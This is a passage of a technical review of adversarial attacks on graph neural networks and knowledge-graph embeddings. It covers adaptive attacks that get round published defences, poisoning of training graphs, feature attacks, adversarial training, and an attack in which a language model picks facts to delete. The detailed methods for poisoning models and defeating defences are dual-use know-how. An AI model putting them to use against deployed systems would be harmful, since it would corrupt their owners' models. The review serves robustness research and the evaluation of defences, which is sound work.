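The attacker in these tests knows the data, the model, its weights and the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues began with existing attacks and looked for the part of each defence that blocked the gradient or made it unstable. While searching for changes to the graph, they replaced that part with a smoother substitute or left it out. They then tested the altered graph on the original defence.

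The Jaccard filter took half an hour to break, because the attacker only has to ignore links that the filter would delete. The low-rank filter took about three days. Nettack wastes its budget on links that this filter removes, and the gradient through the singular vectors is too unstable to follow. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each new link would survive. If $\mathbf{v}_1,\dots,\mathbf{v}_r$ are the eigenvectors that the filter keeps, a link between nodes $i$ and $j$ gets the weight

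$$w_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ii}+P_{jj}), \qquad P_{ii} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k(i)^2$$

$P_{ii}$ measures how strongly node $i$ is represented in the patterns the filter keeps. The attacker leaves the filtered original graph fixed and adds each change multiplied by its weight, which gives a usable gradient.

Suppose a hub is linked to four other nodes, a target has no links, and the filter keeps two singular values. $P$ is 1 for the hub, 0.25 for each of the four nodes and 0 for the target. A link from the target to the hub gets an estimated weight of 0.5, and a link to one of the four nodes gets 0.125. The real filter keeps the whole link to the hub and about 36% of the other link, so the estimates are too low but in the right order. In Cora-ML, links to high-degree nodes were especially effective. Changing 2% of the links, or about 100, lowered the defended model's accuracy to less than 24%.

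The other defences required different changes to the attack. GNNGuard gives no gradient for links below its similarity threshold, so the attacker moves the threshold to a point in the calculation where it no longer blocks the gradient. The soft median measures distances only between neighbours, so the attacker calculates them for all nodes to find which new links would do harm. Pro-GNN was the hardest to attack. Attacks on it worked only if the model's owner trained with the same random seed as the attacker, until Mujkanovic and colleagues optimised them against several models with different seeds. For poisoning, they also combined Metattack's derivative through the training steps with PGD's fractional links, which lets the attacker revise earlier choices.

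They tested the defences on Cora-ML and Citeseer. They tuned each defence, and the undefended GCN, for robustness, to avoid dismissing a defence because of poor settings. For each attack budget, they plotted the accuracy that remained under the strongest attack. They measured robustness against untargeted attacks as the area between this curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores links, because below that accuracy it would be better to discard the graph. For targeted attacks, they used the whole area under the curve.

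On average, the adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% compared with attacks transferred from a GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and the soft median kept an advantage in some settings, GRAND mainly on Citeseer. These results are still upper bounds on robustness, since a better attack could lower them.

An attack built for one defence often worked on others too, but in 15 of 16 cases the attack tailored to a defence did the most damage to it. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. Passing this test is weak evidence of robustness, since the low-rank filter would have passed part of it if the collection had not included the graphs made to break that filter.

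### Searching a large graph in blocks

Researchers use small graphs such as Cora-ML and Citeseer partly because most defences are too slow for larger ones. Many attacks also scale poorly. PGD stores a number for every pair of nodes and needs about 20 GB of memory for Pubmed, which has 19,717 papers. For ogbn-arxiv, with 169,343 papers, the dense adjacency matrix alone would take 115 GB.

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, avoided this by considering only a random block of node pairs at a time. Their attack, PR-BCD, gives each pair in the block a probability of being changed, initially zero. It updates these probabilities with the gradient and, as in PGD, reduces them if their sum exceeds the budget. It then replaces the pairs whose probability is zero with new random pairs. If fewer than half are at zero, it replaces the half of the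 block with the lowest probabilities. After a set number of rounds, the attack stops replacing pairs, refines the probabilities and uses them to sample the actual changes.

The attack's memory use now depends on the size of the block. In ogbn-arxiv, a block of one million node pairs would contain 0.007% of all pairs, and 500 rounds would cover at most 3.5%. The attack can still be as strong as a full search. Changing 10% of the links in Cora-ML reduced a GCN's accuracy to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for PGD. Many different changes probably do about the same harm, so the attacker doesn't need to find the best ones.

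Geisler and colleagues also changed what the attacker maximises. The usual choice, the average cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. With two classes, lowering this probability from 0.20 to 0.05 raises the cross-entropy by 1.39, although the node was already misclassified. Lowering it from 0.55 to 0.45 flips a prediction but adds only 0.20. An attacker with a small budget for the whole graph may therefore spend much of it on nodes that are already wrong. Geisler and colleagues instead use

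$$\tanh\big(\max_{c\neq c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}\big)$$

where $z$ are the class scores and $c^*$ is the correct class. This function is steepest near the decision boundary. In the same example, the useless change is worth 0.11 and the flip 0.40.

PR-BCD let researchers attack networks more than 100 times larger than before. In a network of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the links pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the level of a model that ignores links. In a citation network of 111 million papers, attacks that made changes equal to a quarter of a target's links succeeded about 90% of the time against an undefended model and about 30% against one with the soft median. The soft median weights each neighbour by its distance from the component-wise median. It doesn't compare all pairs of neighbours, so it also works on large graphs.

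### When an attack changes the right answer

Nettack's usual budget allows two more changes than the target node has links, so an attacker can delete all of the node's links and connect it to two nodes of another class. It is then unclear whether a model should still predict the old class. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, using artificial networks where they could calculate the most likely class of every node.

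Each network has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes are linked with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they do not, so an average node has about four links. The features are random numbers around a class mean, and $K$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Because a link is 4.2 times as likely within a class as between classes, each neighbour multiplies the odds that a node belongs to the neighbour's class by about 4.2. If a node has three neighbours of its own class and one of the other, the odds of its own class based on links alone are $4.2^2$, or about 18 to 1. Adding two links to the other class makes these odds even, and adding a third makes the other class more likely, unless the features outweigh the links.

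| Nodes whose most likely class changes (%) | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new link to the other class | 9.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 new links | 25.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 new links | 66.6 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| As many as the node's degree | 55.4 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree plus two | 99.4 | 51.7 | 9.1 |
| *Best possible accuracy from features alone* | *68.4* | *92.6* | *99.3* |

When the features say little, the usual budget changes the right answer for almost every node. A conventional test then counts a model as fooled if it follows the new evidence, and as robust if it ignores it. Gosch and colleagues call the second case over-robustness and measure it as

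$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{semantic}}}{R_{\text{conventional}}}$$

Both terms are the average number of changes a prediction withstands, relative to the node's degree, but the count for $R_{\text{semantic}}$ stops when the most likely class changes. Under a weak attack that links each target to the most similar nodes of the other class, 30.3% of the measured robustness of a GCN was excess at $K = 0.5$, with a budget equal to the degree. Under Nettack, it was 11.4%. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, reduced the excess under the weak attack to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

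This standard doesn't suit every application. Adding false citations to a paper doesn't change its topic, so a network owner who wants to know the topic would want the prediction to stay the same. But if an attacker takes over a genuine social-media account and connects it to other malicious accounts, the network's owner would want the prediction to change. Under strong attacks, the models ranked in the same order on either measure, so the results cast more doubt on absolute figures than on comparisons between models.

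### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is one of the few defences that has held up for images. Mujkanovic and colleagues left it out because its reported gains on graphs seemed to come from other tricks. The aim is to find weights $\theta$ that limit the damage of the worst permitted change:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\hat{G}\in\Phi(G)}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat{G})\big)$$

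In each step of adversarial training, an attack alters the graph to harm the current model, and the model then trains on the altered graph. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found a basic flaw in earlier tests of this method: the training graph contained the test nodes, with their features and genuine links but without their labels, and the attack came only after training. A model could be perfectly robust in these tests by storing the clean graph and using it in place of any altered one, but it couldn't then recognise a real change or classify a new node.

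This problem arose in practice with self-training, in which a first model predicts labels for all unlabelled nodes, including the test nodes, and the final model learns from these predictions. Gosch and colleagues found that most of the gain Xu and colleagues had reported for adversarial training came from self-training. Without self-training, adversarial training sometimes made a GCN less robust. When the two were combined, a more flexible model kept almost constant accuracy on Cora even under severe attacks, because it had memorised which features went with which predicted label.

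They corrected the test by removing the test nodes from the training graph. They also used a model, GPRGNN, that can learn how much to rely on its neighbours. It computes class scores $H$ from each node's features and combines them as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat{A}^k H$$

The weight $\gamma_0$ applies to the node's own scores, $\gamma_1$ to those of its direct neighbours, and so on. A GCN fixes these proportions, whereas GPRGNN learns them during training.

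The last correction was to the attacker's budget, which had limited changes only across the whole graph. A budget of 5% of the links in Cora-ML allows 798 changes, and most nodes have fewer than three links, so an attacker can replace whole neighbourhoods. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN against such an attacker on a small social network, the model learned to ignore the links almost entirely. They therefore extended PR-BCD with a limit for each node, usually half its number of links, rounded down. The new attack, LR-BCD, considers the most promising changes first and accepts each one if the graph and both nodes have budget left. A model trained with this limit still used the links.

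The attacks in the table are adaptive and have a budget of 25% of the test nodes' links. WikiCS is a network of Wikipedia articles, and Squirrel is a heterophilic network. The figures without an attack come from the runs with the per-node limit.

| Accuracy (%) | Cora-ML | Pubmed | WikiCS | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No attack* | | | | |
| GCN | 82.5 | 77.4 | 74.6 | 42.0 |
| GPRGNN | 83.5 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 40.0 |
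| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 83.3 | 80.5 | 73.3 | 37.8 |
| *Attack with a limit per node* | | | | |
| GCN | 48.5 | 52.8 | 35.4 | 15.8 |
| GPRGNN | 57.0 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 28.4 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 74.4 | 74.7 | 62.8 | 33.8 |
| *Attack without a limit per node* | | | | |
| GCN | 38.0 | 39.3 | 30.2 | 6.9 |
| GPRGNN | 46.6 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 15.3 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 69.0 | 68.8 | 54.1 | 28.9 |

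Adversarial training and the flexible GPRGNN model work best together. On Citeseer, under the attack with a limit per node, an ordinary GCN had an accuracy of 45.3%. Adversarial training raised this to 56.2%, and switching to GPRGNN without it raised accuracy to 50.8%. Doing both gave 70.1%, compared with 61.5% for the soft median. Certificates from randomized smoothing rank the models in the same order. For three added links, the certified accuracy on Citeseer was 69.1% for the adversarially trained GPRGNN, 62.0% for the soft median and 1.7% for the GCN, so weak attacks alone don't explain the gain.

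The limit per node makes the attack milder in one respect, because nodes with a single link, usually the easiest to attack, have a budget of zero. The training also helps only against evasion. As Mujkanovic and colleagues point out, it needs a clean graph, and on a poisoned graph it could train the model to retain the attacker's changes.

### A large benchmark of existing attacks

In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues published a benchmark of seven attacks and eight defences on six networks, with over 453,000 experiments. They tuned every victim model on clean data, as an owner would, and repeated each test on five random splits of the data, with three runs per split. Each run had 50 targets, all correctly classified before the attack: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten the model classified most confidently, the ten it classified least confidently, and ten chosen at random.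 For one pair of attack and model, tuning alone shifted the misclassification rate by an average of 15 percentage points.

The benchmark includes a simple attack, L1D-RND, that uses no gradients or surrogate model. It uses the degree and features of nodes to choose which ones to connect. Against undefended models on the three homophilous citation networks, it was the weakest of the seven attacks on average, while Nettack was usually the strongest with budgets of two to five changes. Against defended models on the same networks, however, L1D-RND did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. The more elaborate attacks exploit weaknesses of an undefended surrogate, and the defences may remove those weaknesses.

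High-degree nodes were hard to attack even without a defence. On the citation networks, the seven poisoning attacks caused average misclassification rates of only 5% to 28% for the nodes with the most links. This fits the averaging example, in which a node with 20 links needs 22 new ones to flip. Mujkanovic and colleagues could get nearly all nodes misclassified, whatever their degree, because they let the budget grow with the number of links, whereas Ngo and colleagues allowed at most five changes.

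GNNGuard was the best defence on the citation networks. With one change per target, its average misclassification rate was 5.0% for evasion and 5.9% for poisoning. On Chameleon, a heterophilic network, GNNGuard deleted every link, so the model ignored the graph. The misclassification rate was zero because attacks on links could no longer affect the model. Another defence, RUNG, kept the rate on the two heterophilic networks below 3% for evasion with one change. For poisoning, the rate was between 6% and 21%, depending on the attack.

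These results seem to contradict those of Mujkanovic and colleagues, who found that GNNGuard and the other six defences lost a large part of their reported gains, but the two studies assume different attackers. Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks designed to get around a defence's core mechanism, because they wanted to model a setting in which neither side knows the other's method. They did run PR-BCD directly on defended models, but it did little better than the version that uses a surrogate, possibly because a direct attack gets no gradient from links that a defence has cut off. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to fix this problem by hand. GNNGuard may therefore be useful against an attacker who doesn't expect it, but the benchmark provides no evidence that it would stop one who does.

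Speed also limits the attacks. On ogbn-arxiv, only three of the seven finished within 120 hours. The strongest of the three, SGA, made a GCN misclassify 37% of the targets with one change and 59% with five.

### Transformers and language models

Graph transformers let a node draw on distant nodes directly, without passing messages along every link in between. Some represent the graph through quantities such as the number of steps between two nodes, which takes only whole-number values and so gives no gradient. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* describes smooth substitutes for the most common components of this kind, similar to those Mujkanovic and colleagues used to break defences. The resulting adaptive attacks on five transformers showed that small changes to links can make accuracy collapse, in some cases more than in ordinary graph neural networks. Adversarial training with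 the same attacks made the transformers considerably more robust than ordinary graph neural networks. As with GPRGNN, the flexible architecture was an advantage only after suitable training.

Other researchers kept the graph neural network and improved its input. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, from March 2026, covers eight ways of using a language model to turn a node's text into features, each combined with three graph neural networks. It tests the resulting 24 models against six attacks on links and three on texts, which change characters, words or whole sentences. The models were more accurate than those with simple text features, and attacks reduced their accuracy by a smaller proportion, especially when the attacker made many changes.

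A language model may have been trained on Cora or Pubmed and memorised the correct answers. The tests therefore included a citation network released after many of the language models, and the researchers found that such leaks did not systematically explain the gains. They attribute the robustness to features that contain more information about a node's class and its links. Lei and colleagues' results with fake papers also suggest this. Combining changes to links and texts made the attacks stronger. Using the new features to clean the graph made the models more robust, and in some cases more accurate than on the clean graph. But the attackers knew nothing about the victim model, so these results, like those of the first defences, may not hold against an attacker who does.

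### A formula for attacks on features

Most of this retesting concerned links. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, published in October, studied changes to node features instead. Without the non-linear steps, a change $\Delta X$ to the features of a GCN with $L$ layers changes its class scores by $\hat{A}^L\,\Delta X\,W$, where $W$ is the product of all the weight matrices. If the attacker can change every node and the sum of the squared changes is at most $\gamma$, the largest effect comes from

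$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\lVert\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}\rVert}\;\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}$$

The column vector depends only on the graph and determines how much to change each node. The row vector $\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}$ depends only on the weights and gives the direction in which they amplify a change most. Mafi and colleagues call this separation of graph and weights the separation principle. The size of the change at each node is proportional to the square root of its degree, counting its link to itself, so a node with 15 links to other nodes changes twice as much as one with 3. High-degree nodes are hard to mislead by adding links, but they are the best places to plant false features because they pass them on to many other nodes.

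Mafi and colleagues derived a similar formula for attacking a single target and rounded the result to whole words. With five changed features per target, their attack succeeded on 23.0% of the targets in Cora and took 5 milliseconds per target. Nettack, when limited to changing features, succeeded on 19.5% and took 352 milliseconds per target. On Citeseer, their attack succeeded on 19.5% of the targets and Nettack on 10.5%.

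The formula gives the worst case only for the simplified model. On a real GCN with continuous features, PGD did more damage than the formula when it could change all nodes within the same budget. It lowered accuracy by 76.2 percentage points on Cora-ML, compared with 57.4 for the formula, and by 64.1 points on Pubmed, compared with 43.7.

Because the formula requires no search, adversarial training with it also takes little compute. Mafi and colleagues add a penalty for any shift in the model's output when the features move by $\Delta X^*$ or $-\Delta X^*$. The penalty raised accuracy under their own attack from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer, and lowered accuracy without an attack by 0.5 and 1.7 points, respectively. On Pubmed, accuracy under attack rose only from 40.6% to 42.6%. They did not test the trained models against an adaptive attacker, who could shift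 the features in a direction the penalty does not cover.

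## Attacking embeddings without access to the model, 2021–2026

The first attacks on knowledge-graph embeddings needed the target model's trained vectors, and several of Bhardwaj and colleagues' attribution methods also needed its gradients. Someone who edits an open knowledge graph usually has neither. From 2021, researchers instead looked for influential facts using the scores a model returns, rules learned from the graph, and language models that process the names of entities and relations.

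### Learning from a falling score

In *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs*, Banerjee, Chu and colleagues (2021) replaced gradients with reinforcement learning, as Dai and colleagues had done for graph neural networks. Their program, RATA, adds facts one at a time and learns from how far the target's score falls. Three networks choose the head, the relation and the tail in turn, which reduces the options for each added fact to about 31,000 in FB15k.

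Banerjee and colleagues also wanted the added facts to look credible. They assume that a moderator checks new facts with the embedding model itself, so a fact with a score of $s$ carries a risk of $1-s$. With a total risk budget of 0.8, the attacker can add one fact with a score of 0.2 or four facts with a score of 0.8. After $T$ steps, the program receives the reward

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{T}+\varepsilon\Big)\big(s_{\text{before}}-s_{\text{after}}\big)$$

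where $s_{\text{before}}$ and $s_{\text{after}}$ are the target's scores and $\varepsilon$ is a constant below 1. The first factor favours many inconspicuous additions over a few implausible ones.

On 100 high-scoring targets from WN18, RATA lowered TransE's MRR from 0.41 to 0.29 with only 80% of the risk budget, matching the additions of Zhang and colleagues. With the full budget, it lowered the MRR to 0.26. Against DistMult, CRIAGE still lowered the MRR slightly more than RATA did, to 0.27 rather than 0.28 on WN18 and to 0.18 rather than 0.21 on FB15k. Most of these differences are smaller than the ones random changes produced in earlier tests with 100 targets.

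RATA doesn't need the model's internals, but it needs feedback from many trials. By default, it tries 100 sets of facts for each target, and the score $s_{\text{after}}$ for each set comes from a model retrained on the altered graph. A real attacker would have to wait for the owner to retrain after every trial or practise on a substitute model.

### Finding the rule behind a prediction

*Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) describes an attack that needs only the training graph. The attack runs a program called AnyBURL for 100 seconds to learn rules from the graph. One example is that a person born in a city has the nationality of the country the city is in. Each rule has a confidence, which is the share of its predictions that are correct. The confidence of the example rule is 0.76.

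For each target, the attacker takes the most confident rule that predicts it and deletes a fact the rule relies on. If the target is that Miyuki Sawashiro is Japanese, the attacker deletes either the fact that she was born in Tokyo or the fact that Tokyo is in Japan. To add a fact instead, the attacker replaces one entity in such a fact with a random one that never occurs in that position with that relation, which produces a senseless statement about one of the target's entities. Finding both changes takes about 0.05 seconds per target.

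Betz and colleagues also found a flaw in how Bhardwaj and colleagues measured damage. A filtered ranking ignores other true answers, but after the attack, Bhardwaj and colleagues' procedure dropped the deleted facts and most of the test facts from the filter. Suppose the target is that German is an official language of Switzerland, and the model ranks French above it. German counts as first while the fact about French is in the filter, but dropping that fact moves German to second and cuts its reciprocal rank from 1 to 0.5, although the model hasn't changed. In one demonstration, this procedure lowered the MRR from 1.00 to 0.76 without any attack or retraining. With the attack, the MRR was 0.62.

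The flaw changes how to interpret the earlier FB15k-237 results, in which 100 random deletions anywhere in the graph lowered DistMult's MRR from 1.00 to 0.68. With the corrected filter, retraining on the unaltered graph lowers MRR only to 0.87, so near-ties among the targets explain less than half of the earlier drop. The filter probably explains most of the rest. The table gives corrected figures, averaged over five runs with one change per target.

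| MRR of the target facts | ComplEx | DistMult | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WN18RR* | | | |
| Retraining only | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| Deletion: random, next to the target | 0.890 | 0.916 | 0.901 |
| Deletion: similar gradients | 0.273 | 0.237 | 0.174 |
| Deletion: rules | 0.278 | 0.244 | 0.175 |
| Addition: similar gradients | 0.887 | 0.894 | 0.927 |
| Addition: rules | 0.874 | 0.876 | 0.878 |
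| *FB15k-237* | | | |
| Retraining only | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.821 |
| Deletion: random, next to the target | 0.873 | 0.869 | 0.818 |
| Deletion: similar gradients | 0.814 | 0.823 | 0.784 |
| Deletion: rules | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.775 |

Rule-based attacks did about as much damage as gradient-based ones, so an attacker loses little by not seeing the model. On FB15k-237, however, no method lowered the MRR by more than 0.05 beyond the effect of retraining.

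The rules also show why the two graphs differ. Many targets in WN18RR use the relation "derivationally related form", which holds in both directions. The model predicts that "breakable" is related to "break" because the training set contains the reverse, and deleting that one fact removes the main evidence. The evidence in FB15k-237 is more redundant, and other rules also infer Sawashiro's nationality from the facts that she lives in Tokyo and is a Japanese voice actor. An attack limited to one deletion therefore mainly measures how many independent pieces of evidence the graph contains for each target.

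### Weakening rules across the whole graph

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, use rules to lower a model's overall performance without knowing the test facts. They learn rules with two premises and keep the 50 most confident ones for each relation. A fact gets a high influence score if confident rules predict it from other facts, and the attacker deletes the highest-scoring facts. These deletions remove the rules' conclusions and so leave the model with fewer examples of the patterns the rules describe, whereas Betz and colleagues delete a premise so that a rule no longer leads to the target.

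To add facts, they start from the ten least confident rules per relation and make them worse by replacing one premise. The replacement can't be arbitrary. A rule that requires something to be both a birthplace and the holder of a job applies to nothing in the graph and so produces no false facts. They therefore choose the relation $r'$ that most often occurs at the same entities as the original relation $r$:

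$$\text{cor}(r\to r') = \frac{\text{number of entities with both } r \text{ and } r'}{\text{number of entities with } r}$$

A corrupted rule might state that people were born in the country where they studied. The attacker applies such rules to the graph to generate false facts, then adds a sample of them. The table shows the effect of deleting or adding facts equal to 10% of the training set, about 8,700 in WN18RR and 27,200 in FB15k-237. CompGCN is a graph neural network for knowledge graphs.

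| MRR on all test facts | TransE | DistMult | ComplEx | CompGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WN18RR* | | | | |
| No attack | 0.202 | 0.393 | 0.449 | 0.464 |
| Random deletion | 0.183 | 0.355 | 0.401 | 0.405 |
| Deletion by rules | 0.179 | 0.334 | 0.387 | 0.376 |
| Random addition | 0.187 | 0.396 | 0.440 | 0.444 |
| Addition by corrupted rules | 0.154 | 0.244 | 0.333 | 0.458 |
| *FB15k-237* | | | | |
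| No attack | 0.294 | 0.254 | 0.270 | 0.352 |
| Random deletion | 0.268 | 0.235 | 0.251 | 0.304 |
| Deletion by rules | 0.267 | 0.231 | 0.249 | 0.317 |
| Random addition | 0.248 | 0.257 | 0.276 | 0.346 |
| Addition by corrupted rules | 0.248 | 0.239 | 0.259 | 0.348 |

The clearest success came from adding facts to WN18RR, which cut DistMult's MRR by more than a third. Its Hits@10 fell only from 52.9% to 47.7%, so many correct answers lost first place but stayed in the top ten. Random additions did no harm. The attack depended on the choice of replacement relation in the corrupted rules, since DistMult's MRR stayed at 0.399 when that relation was random.

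Rules helped much less with deletions. In FB15k-237, rule-based deletion was hardly better than random deletion for the three simpler models and worse for CompGCN. Zhao and colleagues emphasise the drop in Hits@10, which was larger with their deletions than with random ones for all four models, but the difference in FB15k-237 was less than two percentage points. The gap was wider for models that rely on rules. RNNLogic's Hits@10 in WN18RR fell from 52.5% to 36.3%, compared with 46.6% after random deletion.

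### Multiple-choice questions for a language model

A language model can use the meaning of names, which rule learners treat as arbitrary labels. PLM-Attack, published in 2024, converts facts into vectors with a pre-trained language model, adjusts the model with random walks over the graph, and selects facts close to the target. *LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, October 2025) has a language model choose the fact and explain its choice.

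The attack first collects every fact that shares an entity with the target. In FB15k-237 there can be far too many for one prompt, and long lists made the language model switch back and forth between options until it risked running out of tokens. A second language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, therefore shortens the list to the facts most similar to the target. Li and colleagues fine-tuned this model to classify facts as true or false. They also gave it a summary of each entity's surroundings several links deep, because similar wording alone is misleading. For example, the closest match to "20th United States Congress" is the 21st Congress rather than a member of the 20th.

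Qwen3-8B then receives the short list as a multiple-choice question with a worked example. For additions, it also chooses an entity to insert into the selected fact, from central entities two or three links away from the target. Li and colleagues attacked only test facts that all four victim models ranked first, and made one change per target.

| MRR after one deletion per target | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
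|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WN18RR* | | | | |
| Random | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Rules (AnyBURL) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| PLM-Attack | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| LLMAtKGE | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| *FB15k-237* | | | | |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Rules (AnyBURL) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| PLM-Attack | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| LLMAtKGE | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

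LLMAtKGE was the best deletion attack against three of the four models on WN18RR, but on FB15k-237 it barely beat random deletion against DistMult. The low figures for random deletion on FB15k-237 resemble those from before Betz and colleagues corrected the filter, so part of the apparent damage probably comes from the measurement. Additions were again weak. On WN18RR, LLMAtKGE's additions left the MRR at 0.81 to 0.92, and the rule-based additions did more damage to DistMult and ComplEx.

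The worked example for WN18RR shows the target's mirror image as the triple to delete, which exploits the weakness Betz and colleagues had identified. Without the example but with entity descriptions, DistMult's MRR was 0.32 instead of 0.22. In a case study on "feverish" and "pyrexia", the fine-tuned filter had ranked the mirror image first before the list was passed to Qwen. Much of the attack's success on this graph may therefore come from the filter and the worked example.

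Qwen's explanations are easy to read. Its explanation for the same target was that the two mirror-image facts reinforce each other. But Qwen has no access to the embedding model, so even a convincing explanation is a guess about what that model has learned. The drop in rank after retraining is the evidence that the chosen fact mattered.

### Sorting facts by plausibility

In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues tested whether the plausibility scores that a prediction service returns reveal which training facts matter most. They simulated the service with a model they trained themselves, rather than querying a real one, and used it to score all the training facts. They then sorted the facts from least to most plausible and divided them into ten equal bands. The simulated attacker picks facts at random from one band and replaces the head, relation or tail of each with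 a random alternative.

The 9,792 experiments covered eight embedding models, five graphs, budgets of 2%, 4% and 6% of the training facts, and six random seeds per setting. The baseline, adapted from a study by Kapoor and colleagues, corrupts facts drawn at random from the whole graph. DualE, which represents relations as combined rotations and shifts, had the largest loss. Its MRR fell by 44.5% when the attack corrupted 6% of the facts in WN18RR, compared with 30.9% under random corruption.

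In dense graphs, corrupting facts with medium to high scores usually did the most damage. An average entity in Kinship's training set appears in 164 facts, so the model learns little from a fact that fits badly, while many other facts support the most plausible ones. In WN18RR and NELL-995-h100, where an average entity appears in only four or five facts, corrupting low-scoring facts often did the most damage, perhaps because they were among the few facts about a rare entity. This explanation is plausible, but Memariani and colleagues did not measure how much support individual facts have.

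The comparison with random corruption favours the attack. For each model, graph and budget, the attack's figure is the worst of ten bands, chosen after the results were known, while the baseline has only one setting. If the bands made no difference and the averages over six seeds varied with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the worst of ten would still exceed the true mean by about 3 points. The attack's median advantage across the 120 published comparisons is 2.7 points.

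Variation of this size is likely. Random corruption of FB15k-237 reduced the MRR of the model Keci by 4.4% at a budget of 2%, by 11.9% at 4%, but by only 9.3% at 6%. Under the attack, DualE's MRR on WN18RR fell by 37.7% at 2% and by 32.4% at 4%, although the larger budget should do more harm.

Random corruption did more damage than the most damaging band in 5 of the 120 comparisons. With RotatE on UMLS, a medical graph, it reduced MRR by 10.1% at the largest budget, against 6.3% for the attack. If the bands were irrelevant, random corruption would be the most damaging of the eleven settings in about 11 of the 120 comparisons. The observed 5 is lower, but not by enough to show that the bands matter. Chance is also a problem for the significance tests, which compare each band with random corruption at the 5% level. With 1,200 such comparisons, about 30 would wrongly show the attack to be more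 harmful.

The better evidence is that the harmful bands lie close together and recur across models, which wouldn't happen by chance. A real attacker would have to choose the band in advance, so a fair test of the attack's strength would do the same, for instance with the seventh to ninth in dense graphs, and then measure the damage with new seeds.

### Margins instead of raw scores

Raw scores for different relations aren't directly comparable. In a paper presented in November, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Margins*, compared each fact only with other answers to the same question. For a training fact $(h,r,t)$, the separation margin is

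$$\text{Sep}(h,r,t) = f(h,r,t) - Q_{0.99}\big(\{f(h,r,e) : (h,r,e)\ \text{is not a training fact}\}\big)$$

where $Q_{0.99}$ is the score that 99% of the other answers do not exceed. Suppose France scores 6.5 as the country of which Paris is the capital, and 99% of the other entities score at most 4. The margin is 2.5. If a person's profession also scores 6.5, but the boundary for that question is 7, the margin is −0.5.

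A fact with a positive margin can rank much lower in some graphs than in others. In WN18RR, about 400 wrong answers can score above the boundary, so a fact with a small positive margin may still rank in the hundreds. In Nations, which has 14 entities, the boundary is close to the score of the best wrong answer.

Memariani and colleagues sorted the training facts by margin and deleted 2% to 10% of them from the bottom, the top or one of three regions in between. To add facts, they kept the head and relation of a training fact and chose a new tail from a low, middle or high region of the other answers. They tested both attacks on seven graphs and six models.

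Deleting facts from the middle regions most often did the most damage. In UMLS, deleting 10% of the facts lowered the MRR by 19% to 25%, depending on the model. Memariani and colleagues suggest that the model has barely learned the facts with the lowest margins, and that other facts support those with the highest.

Low-margin additions were usually the most harmful, but with the same budget they did less damage than deletions, at most 7.3% in UMLS. Additions with the highest margins often improved the model, raising DistMult's MRR by up to 11.4% in CoDEx-S, an extract of general facts, and ComplEx's by up to 15.1% in WN18RR. Some of these additions may be true facts missing from the graph. However, the procedure excludes only facts already in the training set, so it may also add test facts, in which case part of the gain would come from training on the answers.

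These results have the same selection problem as the ten bands. For each setting, the published tables show only the strongest of six variants, including random changes, and each configuration was run only once, for 5,082 experiments in total. A single figure can therefore be misleading. The largest drop was 60.9%, for Keci on FB15k-237 with 10% of the facts deleted, but with 8% deleted the drop was 12.3%. The same 60.9% drop also appears in a second series of tests, which used different methods to choose deletions. Random deletion is the only variant the two series share, so it probably caused this drop.

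In the second series, the attacker couldn't see any of the victim's scores. Memariani and colleagues trained several other embedding models, converted each model's margins to percentile ranks and averaged them. A fact at the 30th, 40th and 50th percentiles, for example, gets a rank of 40. Deleting 10% of the facts in WN18RR according to these averages lowered DistMult's MRR by 30.6%, compared with 17.9% when the attacker used DistMult's own margins. For RotatE, the two figures were 17.4% and 18.1%. Hiding the scores may therefore protect a model very little if the attacker can download the graph and train substitutes.

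## Misleading systems that answer questions from knowledge graphs, 2021–2026

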